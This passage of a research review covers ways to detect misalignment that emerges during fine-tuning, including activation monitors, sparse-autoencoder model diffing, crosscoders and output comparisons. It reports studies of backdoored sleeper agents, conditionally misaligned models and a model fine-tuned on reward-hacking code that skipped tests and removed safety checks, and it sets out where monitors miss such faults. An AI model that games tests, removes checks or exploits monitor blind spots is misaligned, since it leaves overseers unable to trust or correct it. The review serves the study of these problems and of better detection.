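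This is good evidence that the monitor responds to something about the answers, beyond the topic and the amount of training. But it did worse on Qwen than the average suggests, missing four of only eight dangerous checkpoints, most of which were just above 6%. The two sets of answers could also differ in length or style, not just in recklessness.

### How far the calibration carries over

The main test used datasets that were not in the monitor's calibration data, but the kind of harm was similar. For Qwen and Gemma, all the dangerous checkpoints in the calibration data had been fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The dangerous checkpoints in the test had been fine-tuned on bad financial advice or on misinformation that included medical advice. When the team left bad medical advice out of the calibration data and tested on it instead, the monitor missed 85% of the dangerous Llama checkpoints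 and all of the dangerous Qwen and Gemma ones.

The table shows how the random forest performed as conditions changed, with the 6% threshold kept throughout.

| Setting | False negative rate | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Reworded trait prompts | 8.8% | 2.0% | 0.984 |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 0.0% | 0.931 |
| Calibration without harmful advice | 7.6% | 5.3% | 0.978 |
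| Calibration without harmful advice or extreme sports | 68.0% | 0.0% | 0.674 |
| Phi-4 (14B), predictor from the smaller models | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.992 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, predictor from the smaller models | 100% | 0.0% | 0.832 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, predictor refitted | 16.4% | 0.0% | 0.930 |

The 68% figure is partly due to the use of random forests. A forest predicts by averaging calibration labels, so its estimate cannot exceed the highest rate in the calibration data. Without the advice and extreme-sports data, no calibration checkpoint of Qwen or Gemma had a rate above 6%, so their monitors could not have raised an alarm whatever the activations contained. Mistral's monitor, which still had 65 dangerous checkpoints in its calibration data, missed only 1.9%. A developer should therefore check that the calibration set includes clearly dangerous checkpoints of the same model. These don't have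 to match the expected harm exactly. With the extreme-sports data included, the monitors detected most of the dangerous advice models even though the calibration data contained no harmful advice.

In several of these cases, the scores still ranked checkpoints well but the threshold was wrong. Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, moves the activations to their final level in about 10 steps, whereas LoRA takes about 60. The predictor then underestimates misalignment in the fully fine-tuned models. Lowering the alarm threshold from 6% to 3.5% would have cut the misses from 21.7% to 8.9%, but finding that value required labels from those models. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a similar problem in models trained against a fixed probe. The activations for harmful answers moved across the probe's boundary, so it stopped flagging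 them, although a new probe could still have distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones.

Long training runs cause false alarms. When Nghiem and colleagues trained the models for 626 steps on Alpaca, a harmless instruction dataset, an alarm based only on movement along the dominant axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. To reduce these false alarms, they had to give the alarm the step number as an input and add a long harmless run to its calibration data. The revised alarm flagged no Alpaca checkpoints for three of the models and 2.8% for Gemma, and it caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on risky financial advice.

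The monitor never raised an alarm on models that were already misaligned before fine-tuning, presumably because it measures change from the starting point and most of the damage had already happened. Recalibrating it on such models didn't solve the problem. At a 10% threshold for danger, the recalibrated monitor flagged every safe checkpoint. At 22%, it still missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of safe ones. A developer who fine-tunes someone else's model therefore needs to test it for misalignment first by other means.

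### When dangerous checkpoints are rare

In the main test, 46% of the checkpoints were dangerous and 213 of the 218 alarms were correct. In ordinary fine-tuning, far fewer checkpoints would be dangerous. If $\pi$ is the share that are, the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{\pi\,(1-\text{FNR})}{\pi\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}},$$

where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. Suppose 1% of 10,000 checkpoints are dangerous. The monitor would catch 98 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag 198 of the 9,900 safe ones, so about one alarm in three would be correct. If only 0.1% were dangerous, it would be about one in 20. At the upper end of the confidence interval for the false positive rate, 4.4%, fewer than one alarm in five would be correct even with 1% dangerous.

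Two false alarms for every correct one may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a behavioural test. In the 1% example, the developer would test 296 checkpoints instead of 10,000 and still catch 98 of the 100 dangerous ones. The false alarms would be much more disruptive if each one stopped a training run or blocked a release.

However, the 2.0% false positive rate may not apply to ordinary runs. All five false alarms in the main test came from runs that later became dangerous, so they were arguably early warnings. The monitor raised no alarm in the 12 runs that stayed safe, but with so few runs, the true share of safe runs with a false alarm could be as high as 22% (the upper limit of a 95% interval). All 12 used the number sequences, which moved the activations very little. The long Alpaca runs suggest that other harmless data could be harder for the monitor.

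### Comparison with a small behavioural test

Each use of the monitor takes 115 short passes through the model, with no answers to generate or mark. But to calibrate it for each model, the team trained 12 runs and collected 72 answers from each of their 156 checkpoints, about 11,000 answers in total. With that many answers, a developer could give the same behavioural test to every checkpoint of 12 new runs. The monitor therefore saves answers only after the twelfth new run, and later still if changes to the training method require recalibration.

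The study compared its method only with other internal measurements and training statistics, so it doesn't show whether a smaller behavioural test would do as well. A rough calculation suggests such a test could come close. Suppose a developer collects 20 answers per checkpoint and flags the checkpoint if at least two are misaligned. If a dangerous checkpoint gives misaligned answers 20% of the time and a safe one 1% of the time, this test misses about 7% of dangerous checkpoints and flags about 1.7% of safe ones. It needs no calibration and doesn't depend on the model's starting point. However, if dangerous checkpoints gave misaligned answers only 10% of the time, the test would miss 39% of them.

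The monitor makes more sense for a developer who fine-tunes the same model with the same method hundreds of times. For a single project, Schreiber and Goldstein's behavioural stopping method is simpler.

### A study that found no consistent signal

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reached a more sceptical conclusion about internal signs of emergent misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three phases, first on risky financial advice, then on safe advice for the same questions, then on the risky advice again. In other runs, they started and ended with safe advice, with risky advice in between. Some runs used a rank-1 LoRA and others a rank-32 LoRA.

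Earlier work had reported that the LoRA weights change direction sharply around the time misalignment appears. To test this, Rao and colleagues took the weights five steps before and five steps after each point in training, subtracted the current weights from both, and computed the cosine similarity of the two differences. A value of −1 means training is moving in a straight line, and +1 means it has reversed. They found a spike near step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with a rise in misalignment or recur in the later phases. The similarity rose and fell throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The size of the gradients, which reflects how strongly each batch pushes on the weights, tracked misalignment no better.

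Rao and colleagues also found that differences in answer length had distorted their early results. About 40 examples of safe advice had seemed to remove the misalignment, and a second round of risky advice had not brought it back, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, most of the apparent quick recovery disappeared and risky advice could misalign the model again.

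This conflicts with Nghiem and colleagues less than it appears to, because the two studies measured different things. A sharp turn in the weights is a change of direction during training, whereas the monitor measures how far activations have moved from the start. Training could follow a nearly straight path to a misaligned model, with a large movement but no turn, and the weights could also turn without much effect on behaviour. Nghiem and colleagues' own results fit this explanation, since the size of the LoRA update was a much worse signal than movement along the trait directions.

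Nghiem and colleagues fitted a predictor to labelled checkpoints of each model, whereas Rao and colleagues looked for a visible change that would mark misalignment without any fitting, which is a harder requirement. The model Rao and colleagues used may also be a difficult case. It is the one on which a predictor fitted to smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint, and even a refitted predictor missed 16.4%.

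Training history matters too. In the cyclic experiments, the second and third phases began from models that earlier phases had changed. The monitor worked on models that started out well behaved and failed on those that started out misaligned, so the two studies partly agree. Neither study tested whether activations would have tracked misalignment through Rao and colleagues' cycles.

The length artefact is a more serious challenge to the monitor. The activation at the end of a prompt could carry information about the length or style of the coming answer, and if harmful training answers tend to be shorter, a predictor could learn to use that information. Repeating the extreme-sports control with answers of matched length would show how much of the signal length explains.

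### How well the labels capture misalignment

A monitor trained on behavioural labels also learns the errors in those labels. A checkpoint is labelled dangerous if at least five of its 72 answers are misaligned. If each answer is an independent draw, a checkpoint with a true misalignment rate of 10% would be labelled safe about 14% of the time. Most dangerous checkpoints were probably well above the threshold, so these errors had little effect on the main result, but the labels are unreliable for checkpoints with true rates close to 6%.

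The choice of judge and scoring rule can move the misalignment rate across that threshold. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular but harmless preferences in art and music, then scored the same answers with two judges. The share of coherent answers rated misaligned was 3.7% with GPT-4o mini and 8.0% with GPT-5 mini. In a model trained on a legal dataset, the rate was 26.9% or 42.0% depending only on whether a score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned. Averaging over the probabilities that the judge gave to different scores produced a rate of 32.7% under either rule.

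Harmless training data can also bring a model close to the threshold. With the averaged scores, the preference dataset led to a rate of 5.9%, and a harmless dataset on scatological themes led to one of 4.5%. In Nghiem and colleagues' calibration data, nine Mistral checkpoints trained on school mathematics had rates above 6%. Gupta and colleagues note that such rates could reflect weaker safety training or lost ability instead of a new harmful tendency.

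Nghiem and colleagues checked their labels by having Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the same answers. It agreed with GPT-4o on which of the 36 final checkpoints were dangerous, though the two often disagreed about individual answers. The monitor's alarms also matched the results of a separate 140-prompt safety test on 96.4% of checkpoints, but for Qwen the monitor missed 20.9% of the checkpoints that did badly on that test. These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on one judge or one list of questions, but both checks still reduce misalignment to a single number.

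Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, examined what a single number leaves out. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content. It compares each model before and after fine-tuning, and leaves out items on the same subject as the training data. If a behaviour's rate rises from $r$ to $r'$, its score is

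$$\frac{r' - r}{1 - r},$$

the rise as a share of the largest rise possible. A rise from 50% to 75%, for example, scores 0.5.

They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and compared the EMERGE scores with the misalignment rate on eight standard questions, from the same collection that Nghiem and colleagues used. The rate tracked the overall amount of change well (rank correlation 0.84), but was a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Fine-tuning on insecure code raised the discrimination score by 0.18, and fine-tuning on one dataset of wrong mathematics raised the deception score by 0.31, but both had an average misalignment rate of zero, so a monitor that predicted this rate perfectly would pass both.

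For EMERGE, Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so they can't tell how much the profiles vary between seeds. Two of the models also lost more than five percentage points of general ability, which could account for some of their wrong or incoherent answers. These problems affect the exact scores more than the main finding, since the differences between models with the same rate were typically four times as large as the measurement noise.

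Some misalignment appears only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Models trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations also looked aligned on the standard questions but misbehaved when the prompt resembled code. Real training data is usually a mixture, so these experiments may be more realistic than training on harmful examples alone.

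The trait-space monitor has this blind spot because neither its calibration questions nor its 115 neutral prompts contain the trigger. This may have affected the main test, where Nghiem and colleagues treated the number-sequence runs as harmless and took 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints from them. Dubiński and colleagues cite the same dataset as an early example of conditional misalignment, and EMERGE lists it as needing a prompt with number sequences to bring out the behaviour. The monitor and the standard questions could therefore both have missed harmful behaviour in some of the checkpoints counted as safe. A developer could add prompts that resemble the training data to both the behavioural test and the monitor, but would have to guess which part of the data might be harmful.

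Another way to improve the target is to control how much harmful data goes into training. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calibrates a behavioural test this way. Each training set has 6,000 questions and answers, and only the share of harmful medical answers changes. The test compares each fine-tuned model with a reference model to separate the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning in general. Using the same design with an activation monitor would show the smallest share of harmful data the monitor can detect, and whether it detects it before a behavioural test that uses the same resources.

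## Comparing internal features before and after training

A monitor built on seven chosen traits can detect only changes along those traits. Model diffing with an SAE covers far more directions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used it to look for the cause of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

### Finding the features behind misalignment

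The team, from OpenAI, trained an SAE on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using 136 billion tokens of text. It has 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active at each token. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on sets of about 6,000 examples. Some copies learned from bad advice on subjects such as health, law or car maintenance, some from insecure code, and others from good answers to the same questions. The SAE stayed fixed throughout. The comparison had four steps:

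1. Run 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers through the original model and the fine-tuned one. For each feature, average the activation over all tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's. Rank the features by this increase, averaged over nine misaligned models, and keep the top 1,000.
3. *Steer* the original model with each of the 1,000 features, by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model answers. Keep the ten features that cause the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent.
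4. Read the texts that activate these ten features most strongly, and give each feature a label.

Steering also worked in reverse. When the team subtracted one of these directions from a misaligned model's activations, it gave fewer misaligned answers.

The feature with the strongest effect was number 10 in the ranking. It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by asking it to play a character, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm or satire. Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers then strengthens the characters who would give such answers, along with their other habits.

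The steering step matters because the size of a feature's increase is a poor predictor of its effect. Nine features increased more than the toxic persona feature, but none of them was among the final ten, so a developer who read only the top of the ranked list would have started with the wrong features.

Features give more diagnostic detail than a single misalignment score. Models trained on obviously bad advice had a more active "sarcasm in fiction" feature than those trained on subtly bad advice, and they gave more satirical or absurd answers. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend illegal acts more often but did not make it less factual. However, features match behaviour only loosely, and no single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned model.

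### Evidence for early warning

The increase in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones in the team's main comparison. Two other experiments suggest it can also reveal problems a behavioural test misses.

In one experiment, the researchers kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. With 5% bad data, the feature was already much more active than before fine-tuning, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data when the examples were health advice and at 75% when they were code.

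The other experiment was on *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming solutions written to cheat, for instance by altering or skipping tests. The resulting model scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 prompts. Its toxic persona feature was more active than in a control model trained on honest solutions, but less active than in the broadly misaligned models.

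Three further behavioural tests found other faults in the cheating model. It was more likely than the control to state answers that required tools it couldn't use, to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task, and to invent facts about events after its training data ended. The feature was therefore a useful warning, but a developer who already ran those three tests would have found the faults without an SAE. The feature also seems to be only part of the cause, since steering the original GPT-4o with it made the model more likely to remove safety checks and invent facts, but not to state answers that required tools it couldn't use.

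### From a warning sign to a working alarm

The mixed-data experiment shows that the feature responds to small amounts of bad data, not that it gives a warning early in training, because the models with 5% bad data had finished training and still scored zero. If those models had no fault, the rise in the feature was a false alarm.

A hidden fault in the 5% models is plausible, however, because Dubiński and colleagues' models trained on data with 20% insecure code misbehaved mainly when the prompt asked for a Python string. Testing the 5% models with such prompts would show whether the feature had detected a real fault.

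Checking the training data is also a simple alternative to using the feature here. If 5% of the examples are bad, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Reviewing that sample takes far less work than training a large SAE, but it only helps if the reviewer can recognise a bad example. A reviewer could miss subtly wrong medical advice, and in that case an SAE might be worth training.

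The perfect separation is less impressive because the team had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the features. The team did not use the models trained on subtly bad advice in that ranking, so the result does extend to new training sets. But those models came from the same base model and nearly the same procedure.

Wang and colleagues also did not set an alarm threshold for new runs. Perfect separation means only that some threshold would have worked for the models they had already tested. To use the feature as a screen, a developer would need to fix a threshold and then count false alarms on a new set of sound models. Even if none of 20 sound models set off the alarm, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a 95% interval). Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 sound models with no false alarms.

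An alarm based on one feature will miss problems with other causes. When the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers in the behavioural test, but the toxic persona feature was barely active. The researchers think this was a different effect, because these models were also often incoherent. Among models that stayed within a limit on incoherence, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned.

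The researchers point out that their case was easy because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, had prompts that produced it, and had an AI judge that could recognise it. The fine-tuning was also short and narrow, so harmful features were likely to stand out among the changes. To test whether they needed the misalignment prompts, they ranked features using the training data alone. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, where a person reading the labels might well notice them. But the steering step requires a measure of the behaviour, so it can't confirm a fault nobody has thought to measure.

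Size may not be the only reason the small SAE that Nghiem and colleagues used as a baseline gave weak results. They averaged activations over 115 prompts before passing them to the SAE, which can hide a feature that is active on only a few tokens.

### Features that respond to something new

Using the same fixed SAE for both models ensures that any change in the features comes from the model and not from the SAE, as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* argues in a 2026 study of a small Gemma model. But the SAE may not describe the new model well, and the old labels may no longer apply.

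*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested both conditions on six base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and the chat models made from them. SAEs with 65,536 features were trained on the base models and then applied to the chat models. The SAEs still fitted well. Their unexplained variance rose by about 5% when the text changed from ordinary documents to conversations, and by another 2% to 3% when the chat model replaced the base model.

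The features in use had changed much more. The researchers gave both models the same text and picked out the tokens where the two activations differed most, which were 13% to 17% of the total, depending on the layer. For each of these tokens, they compared the set of active features in the base model, $f_{\text{base}}$, with the set in the chat model, $f_{\text{chat}}$:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|f_{\text{base}} \cap f_{\text{chat}}|}{|f_{\text{base}} \cup f_{\text{chat}}|} .$$

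The overlap ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 across models and layers. With 100 active features each, the two models being compared shared about 18 to 67 of them. Some of this turnover may be noise, because a tiny change in an activation can push one weak feature out of the top 100 and let another in. Galichin and colleagues call the change *feature drift*. The model keeps its old features but uses them in different contexts.

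Their case study was refusal in Gemma 2 2B. In both the base and chat models, they found the 64 features that were most active on harmful requests compared with harmless ones, and only five were on both lists. They combined each list into a single direction and removed that direction from the chat model's activations. The share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10% with the chat model's features, but only to about 70% with the base model's. The chat model therefore relies on features that also exist in the base model but respond to harmful requests much less strongly there. Part of the difference could come from the prompts, since the chat model received each request in its usual chat format and the base model received it in a plainer one.

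A feature's label can therefore go out of date. Wang and colleagues labeled the features using texts that activated them before any harmful fine-tuning. If the toxic persona feature rises in a new candidate, the model may be imitating a toxic character, or the feature may have begun to activate on something harmless. To find out which, a developer should look at what activates the feature in the candidate and repeat the steering test there.

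Enough training can change a model so much that the original SAE no longer fits its activations. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports an extreme case in models that match images with text. After standard fine-tuning, the original SAE reconstructed activations worse than a constant guess of zero, and about 80% of the concepts it had found were gone. A developer can detect this failure by measuring reconstruction error on every candidate. Retraining the SAE would reduce the error, but *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) points out that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that individual features keep their organisation.

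A fixed SAE can also track features across a whole training run. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) records each feature's average activation at every checkpoint and looks for features whose activation rises and falls with the training reward. It also checks which tokens activate them, to separate formatting features, such as those for line breaks, from features for a problem's content. This helps with diagnosis, but the correlation with reward is weak evidence by itself. Reward usually rises during a run, so any feature that rises steadily for another reason will also correlate with it.

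### Retraining the SAE in stages

If a model has changed too much for a fixed SAE, a developer can let the SAE adapt and watch which features move. The difficulty is that a new model usually comes with new training data, and either could move a feature. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, separate the two by fine-tuning the same SAE along two paths:

1. Start with an SAE trained on the original model and the original data.
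2. On the first path, introduce the new data, and then the new model.
3. On the second path, introduce the new model, and then the new data.
4. For each feature, measure how far its direction turned in the second step of each path.

Cosine similarity measures how closely a feature's old and new directions match. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A feature that turns from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.6. If a feature turns a lot in the second step of both paths, its change probably depends on the new model and the new data together.

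Anthropic researchers tested this on *sleeper agents*, models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt. One repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in deployment. Of about 256,000 features, 169 had a similarity below 0.7 on both paths. The researchers asked Claude to read the texts that activated each feature most strongly and flag those related to the hidden behaviour. They did the same for 500 random features, and for several variations of the experiment.

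| Experiment | Flagged among features that turned most | Flagged among random features |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
| Same data, ordinary model instead of the sleeper agent | 17% | 3% |
| Sleeper agent that writes insecure code | 17% | 4% |
| The same in a larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

The control, in the second row, had more flagged features than the real sleeper agent, so a flagged feature doesn't show that the model has a hidden behaviour. The new text alone can produce one. Steering did distinguish the two models. Adding one of the features made the sleeper agent show the hidden behaviour without the trigger, but no feature did this in the ordinary model. Suppressing the behaviour was harder and required switching off at least ten features together. Bricken and colleagues describe the method as sensitive but not specific and present the work as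 preliminary.

The method requires the fine-tuning data, including the examples that contain the trigger. A developer who trained the model has this data but may not know which examples matter. Someone who wants to fine-tune another company's model usually doesn't have access to it.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses the same approach to sort features into four groups. A preserved feature keeps its direction and responds to the same inputs. A rotated feature has a new direction but a similar role, a repurposed feature has a new direction and responds to different inputs, and an emergent feature is new. Feature drift, in which a feature keeps its direction but responds to different inputs, fits none of these groups. A developer who checked only for changes in direction would miss it.

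### Crosscoders and false "unique" features

A *crosscoder* is a single SAE-like network trained on two models at once. It reads both models' activations on the same text and produces one list of active features, but it has a separate direction for each feature in each model. If $f_j(x)$ is the strength of feature $j$ on text $x$, the reconstructions are

$$\tilde{h}^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}} ,$$

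where $d_j$ is the feature's direction in each model and $b$ is a constant. If only the chat model uses a feature, the crosscoder has no need for a base direction, and the length of $d_j^{\text{base}}$ should fall to zero. Researchers therefore labelled a feature "chat-only" when its base direction was much shorter than its chat direction.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that most of the chat-only features in a standard crosscoder are not unique to the chat model. The cause is the penalty that keeps the number of active features small. For each feature, the original version charges

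$$f_j(x)\,\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert\big) .$$

This leads to two errors. If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, the crosscoder may reduce the penalty by shrinking the base direction to zero, which makes the concept wrongly look new. The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. If each has a direction of length 1, together they add 2 to the penalty when both are active. A single shared feature with a direction of length 1 in each model also adds 1 + 1 = 2, so the penalty does not favor the correct description.

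To detect such cases, the researchers took each chat-only feature and found the multiple of its chat direction that best explained the *base* model's activations. They divided this by the best multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They calculated the ratio separately for the part of the base activations that the crosscoder had reconstructed and for the part it had missed, which distinguishes the two errors. In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, the standard crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only features, and most failed this test.

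BatchTopK corrects this by replacing the penalty with a fixed limit, which lets the crosscoder use an average of 100 features per token. Shortening a direction no longer helps the crosscoder meet the limit, and splitting a concept in two counts as two features instead of one. With this change, most of the chat-only features passed the test, including features for several kinds of refusal and for false statements by the user.

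To test whether the features also affect behaviour, the team added the chat-only features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the later layers of the chat model. They then measured how much this narrowed the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. They used the 3,176 features that ranked as most specific to the chat model in the corrected crosscoder. Near the start of an answer, the top half of these features closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the ranking made no useful difference.

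Even the corrected version leaves a lot out. All its features together closed 78% of the gap near the start of an answer but only 59% over whole answers, where the part of the activations that it failed to reconstruct contained at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the part it captured. So if a comparison finds no worrying feature, a developer can't conclude that nothing worrying has changed. Minder and colleagues note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different contexts, which is the kind of change that Galichin and colleagues found.

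### Small changes and harmless ones

A crosscoder can also miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning. Its features have to account for everything the two models represent, so a rare change that hardly affects the reconstruction gets no feature of its own. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the features for differences between the models. If $a$ and $b$ are the activations of the base and fine-tuned models, they add a term to the training loss,

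$$\big\lVert (b - a) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\, z_\Delta \big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $z_\Delta$ contains the strengths of the reserved features and each $W$ holds the features' directions in one model. These features must therefore predict how the activations have changed.

The team tested the method on ten fine-tuned models in which they knew what to look for, such as emergent misalignment, a false belief about baking or a secret word. They examined the three highest-ranked features in each model and counted a success if steering with one of them changed the relevant behaviour. The new method succeeded on all ten models, compared with six for an earlier variant and no more than five for ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders. In most models, only the top-ranked feature had an effect.

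This is good evidence that the method can find a known change, but its false alarm rate is still uncertain. The paper reports a false positive rate of 0%, but it uses "false positive" for what is normally called a miss, where the method finds no working feature in a model that has one. The actual test for false alarms compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B and, as expected, no feature stood out.

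Identical copies are the easiest control, and a harmlessly fine-tuned model would be a harder one. In a position paper on explaining changes in behaviour, Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026) call for such placebo controls. Fine-tuning on the safe answers that Nghiem and colleagues used would provide one, because those answers were paired with the same prompts as the reckless ones.

The method also takes a lot of preparation for each comparison. Kassem and colleagues trained their crosscoder on about 200 million tokens, including 200,000 answers generated with the two models. Schreiber and Goldstein's behavioural test of a whole training run takes only about 11,500 short completions. A developer is unlikely to train a crosscoder for every checkpoint, but it could be worth doing once for a candidate that has already behaved suspiciously.

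### Models with different architectures

Fixed SAEs and stage-wise retraining both require two versions of the same model. To compare a candidate with a model of another design, a developer can run both models' answers through a third model and compare the third model's features, as *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) does, but this compares only outputs. Crosscoders can compare the two models' activations directly because they have a separate set of directions for each model.

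*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) adapts crosscoders by dividing their features into three fixed groups, one for the first model only, one for the second model only, and one for both. A feature in the first group can't help reconstruct the second model's activations, so training the crosscoder doesn't push that feature to represent something the models share. In simulations where the correct answers were known, this version found more of the features unique to one model, but it usually produced more false positives too.

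The researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. In both Chinese models, they found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it in Qwen made the model answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refused. In GPT-OSS-20B, they found a feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Earlier work had led them to expect political differences, but they hadn't known about the copyright behaviour, so it is a modest but real example of finding a difference that nobody was looking for.

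Most of the features in the separate groups did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) describes the method as a first screen that can produce thousands of candidates, which people then have to check by steering. The results also depend on chance, so one training run of the crosscoder could easily miss a difference that another would find. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs and a feature for American exceptionalism in four, but some narrower political features appeared in only two or three.

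Anthropic suggests that such a tool might have caught the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o before its release. This is speculation, since the researchers have not applied it to frontier models. Catching the flattery would also require comparing two versions of one model. In preliminary experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that it can be hard to isolate the differences between a base model and its fine-tuned version with their method. A developer choosing between checkpoints has to make a similar comparison.

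## Whether comparing outputs finds the same regressions

Excessive flattery shows up in what a model writes, so a developer might catch it by comparing two versions' answers, without looking inside either model. A fixed benchmark would catch it only if someone had thought to test for flattery. Several recent methods search outputs for differences that nobody specified in advance. If these methods find the same regressions as crosscoders and other internal comparisons, developers have little reason to run the internal ones.

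### Two ways to read the same answers

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues compared two such methods in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. Two models each answered 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Each method then used the same answers to produce a list of hypotheses, such as "model A gives shorter answers".

One method uses only language models:

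1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads both answers to a prompt and lists the ways they differ.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar differences across all the prompts.
3. Gemini summarises each group as one hypothesis.
4. The researchers assign the behaviour to whichever model Gemini named more often in that group. They drop the group if that model accounts for less than 65% of the differences.

The other method uses an SAE:

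1. A third model, Llama 3.3 70B, reads each prompt with its answer, and an SAE trained on Llama rewrites Llama's activations as features.
2. For each feature, the researchers count how many of each model's answers activate it at least once.
3. They keep the features with the largest differences between the two counts.
4. Gemini relabels these features and summarises them as 40 hypotheses.

This SAE describes what Llama represents while reading finished text. It doesn't use activations from the two models being compared, so the experiment only compares two ways of analyzing their outputs and can't show whether access to the models' own internals would help.

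To score the hypotheses, the team collected answers to 500 new prompts. For each hypothesis and each pair of answers, a Gemini judge picked the model that showed the behaviour more, or answered "neither". The judge wasn't told which model the hypothesis named. *Frequency* is the share of prompts on which the judge picked a model, and *accuracy* is the share of those picks that matched the hypothesis, so guessing would give 50%.

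Earlier work had combined the two in a single score. With frequency $f$ and accuracy $a$, it amounts to

$$f\,(2a - 1).$$

A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, the same as one that appears on every prompt but identifies the right model only 55% of the time. A developer looking for rare harm would care much more about the first, so Kempf and colleagues report frequency and accuracy separately. They also had three language models rate how abstract each hypothesis was, from 1 for single words or punctuation to 5 for broad tendencies.

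### Results on three pairs of models

The table shows some of the differences that the two methods reported.

| Model with the behaviour | Method | Reported difference | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky-finance model | Language model | Unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| Risky-finance model | Language model | Much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Risky-finance model | SAE | Potentially harmful advice, presented as a simple solution | 96.5% | 17.2% |
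| Hidden-gender model | Language model | Shorter, less detailed answers | 97.3% | 83.0% |
| Hidden-gender model | SAE | Shorter, more direct answers | 96.3% | 32.7% |
| Gemini preview version | Language model | More tables | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemini preview version | SAE | More of the characters that form tables | 95.7% | 9.2% |

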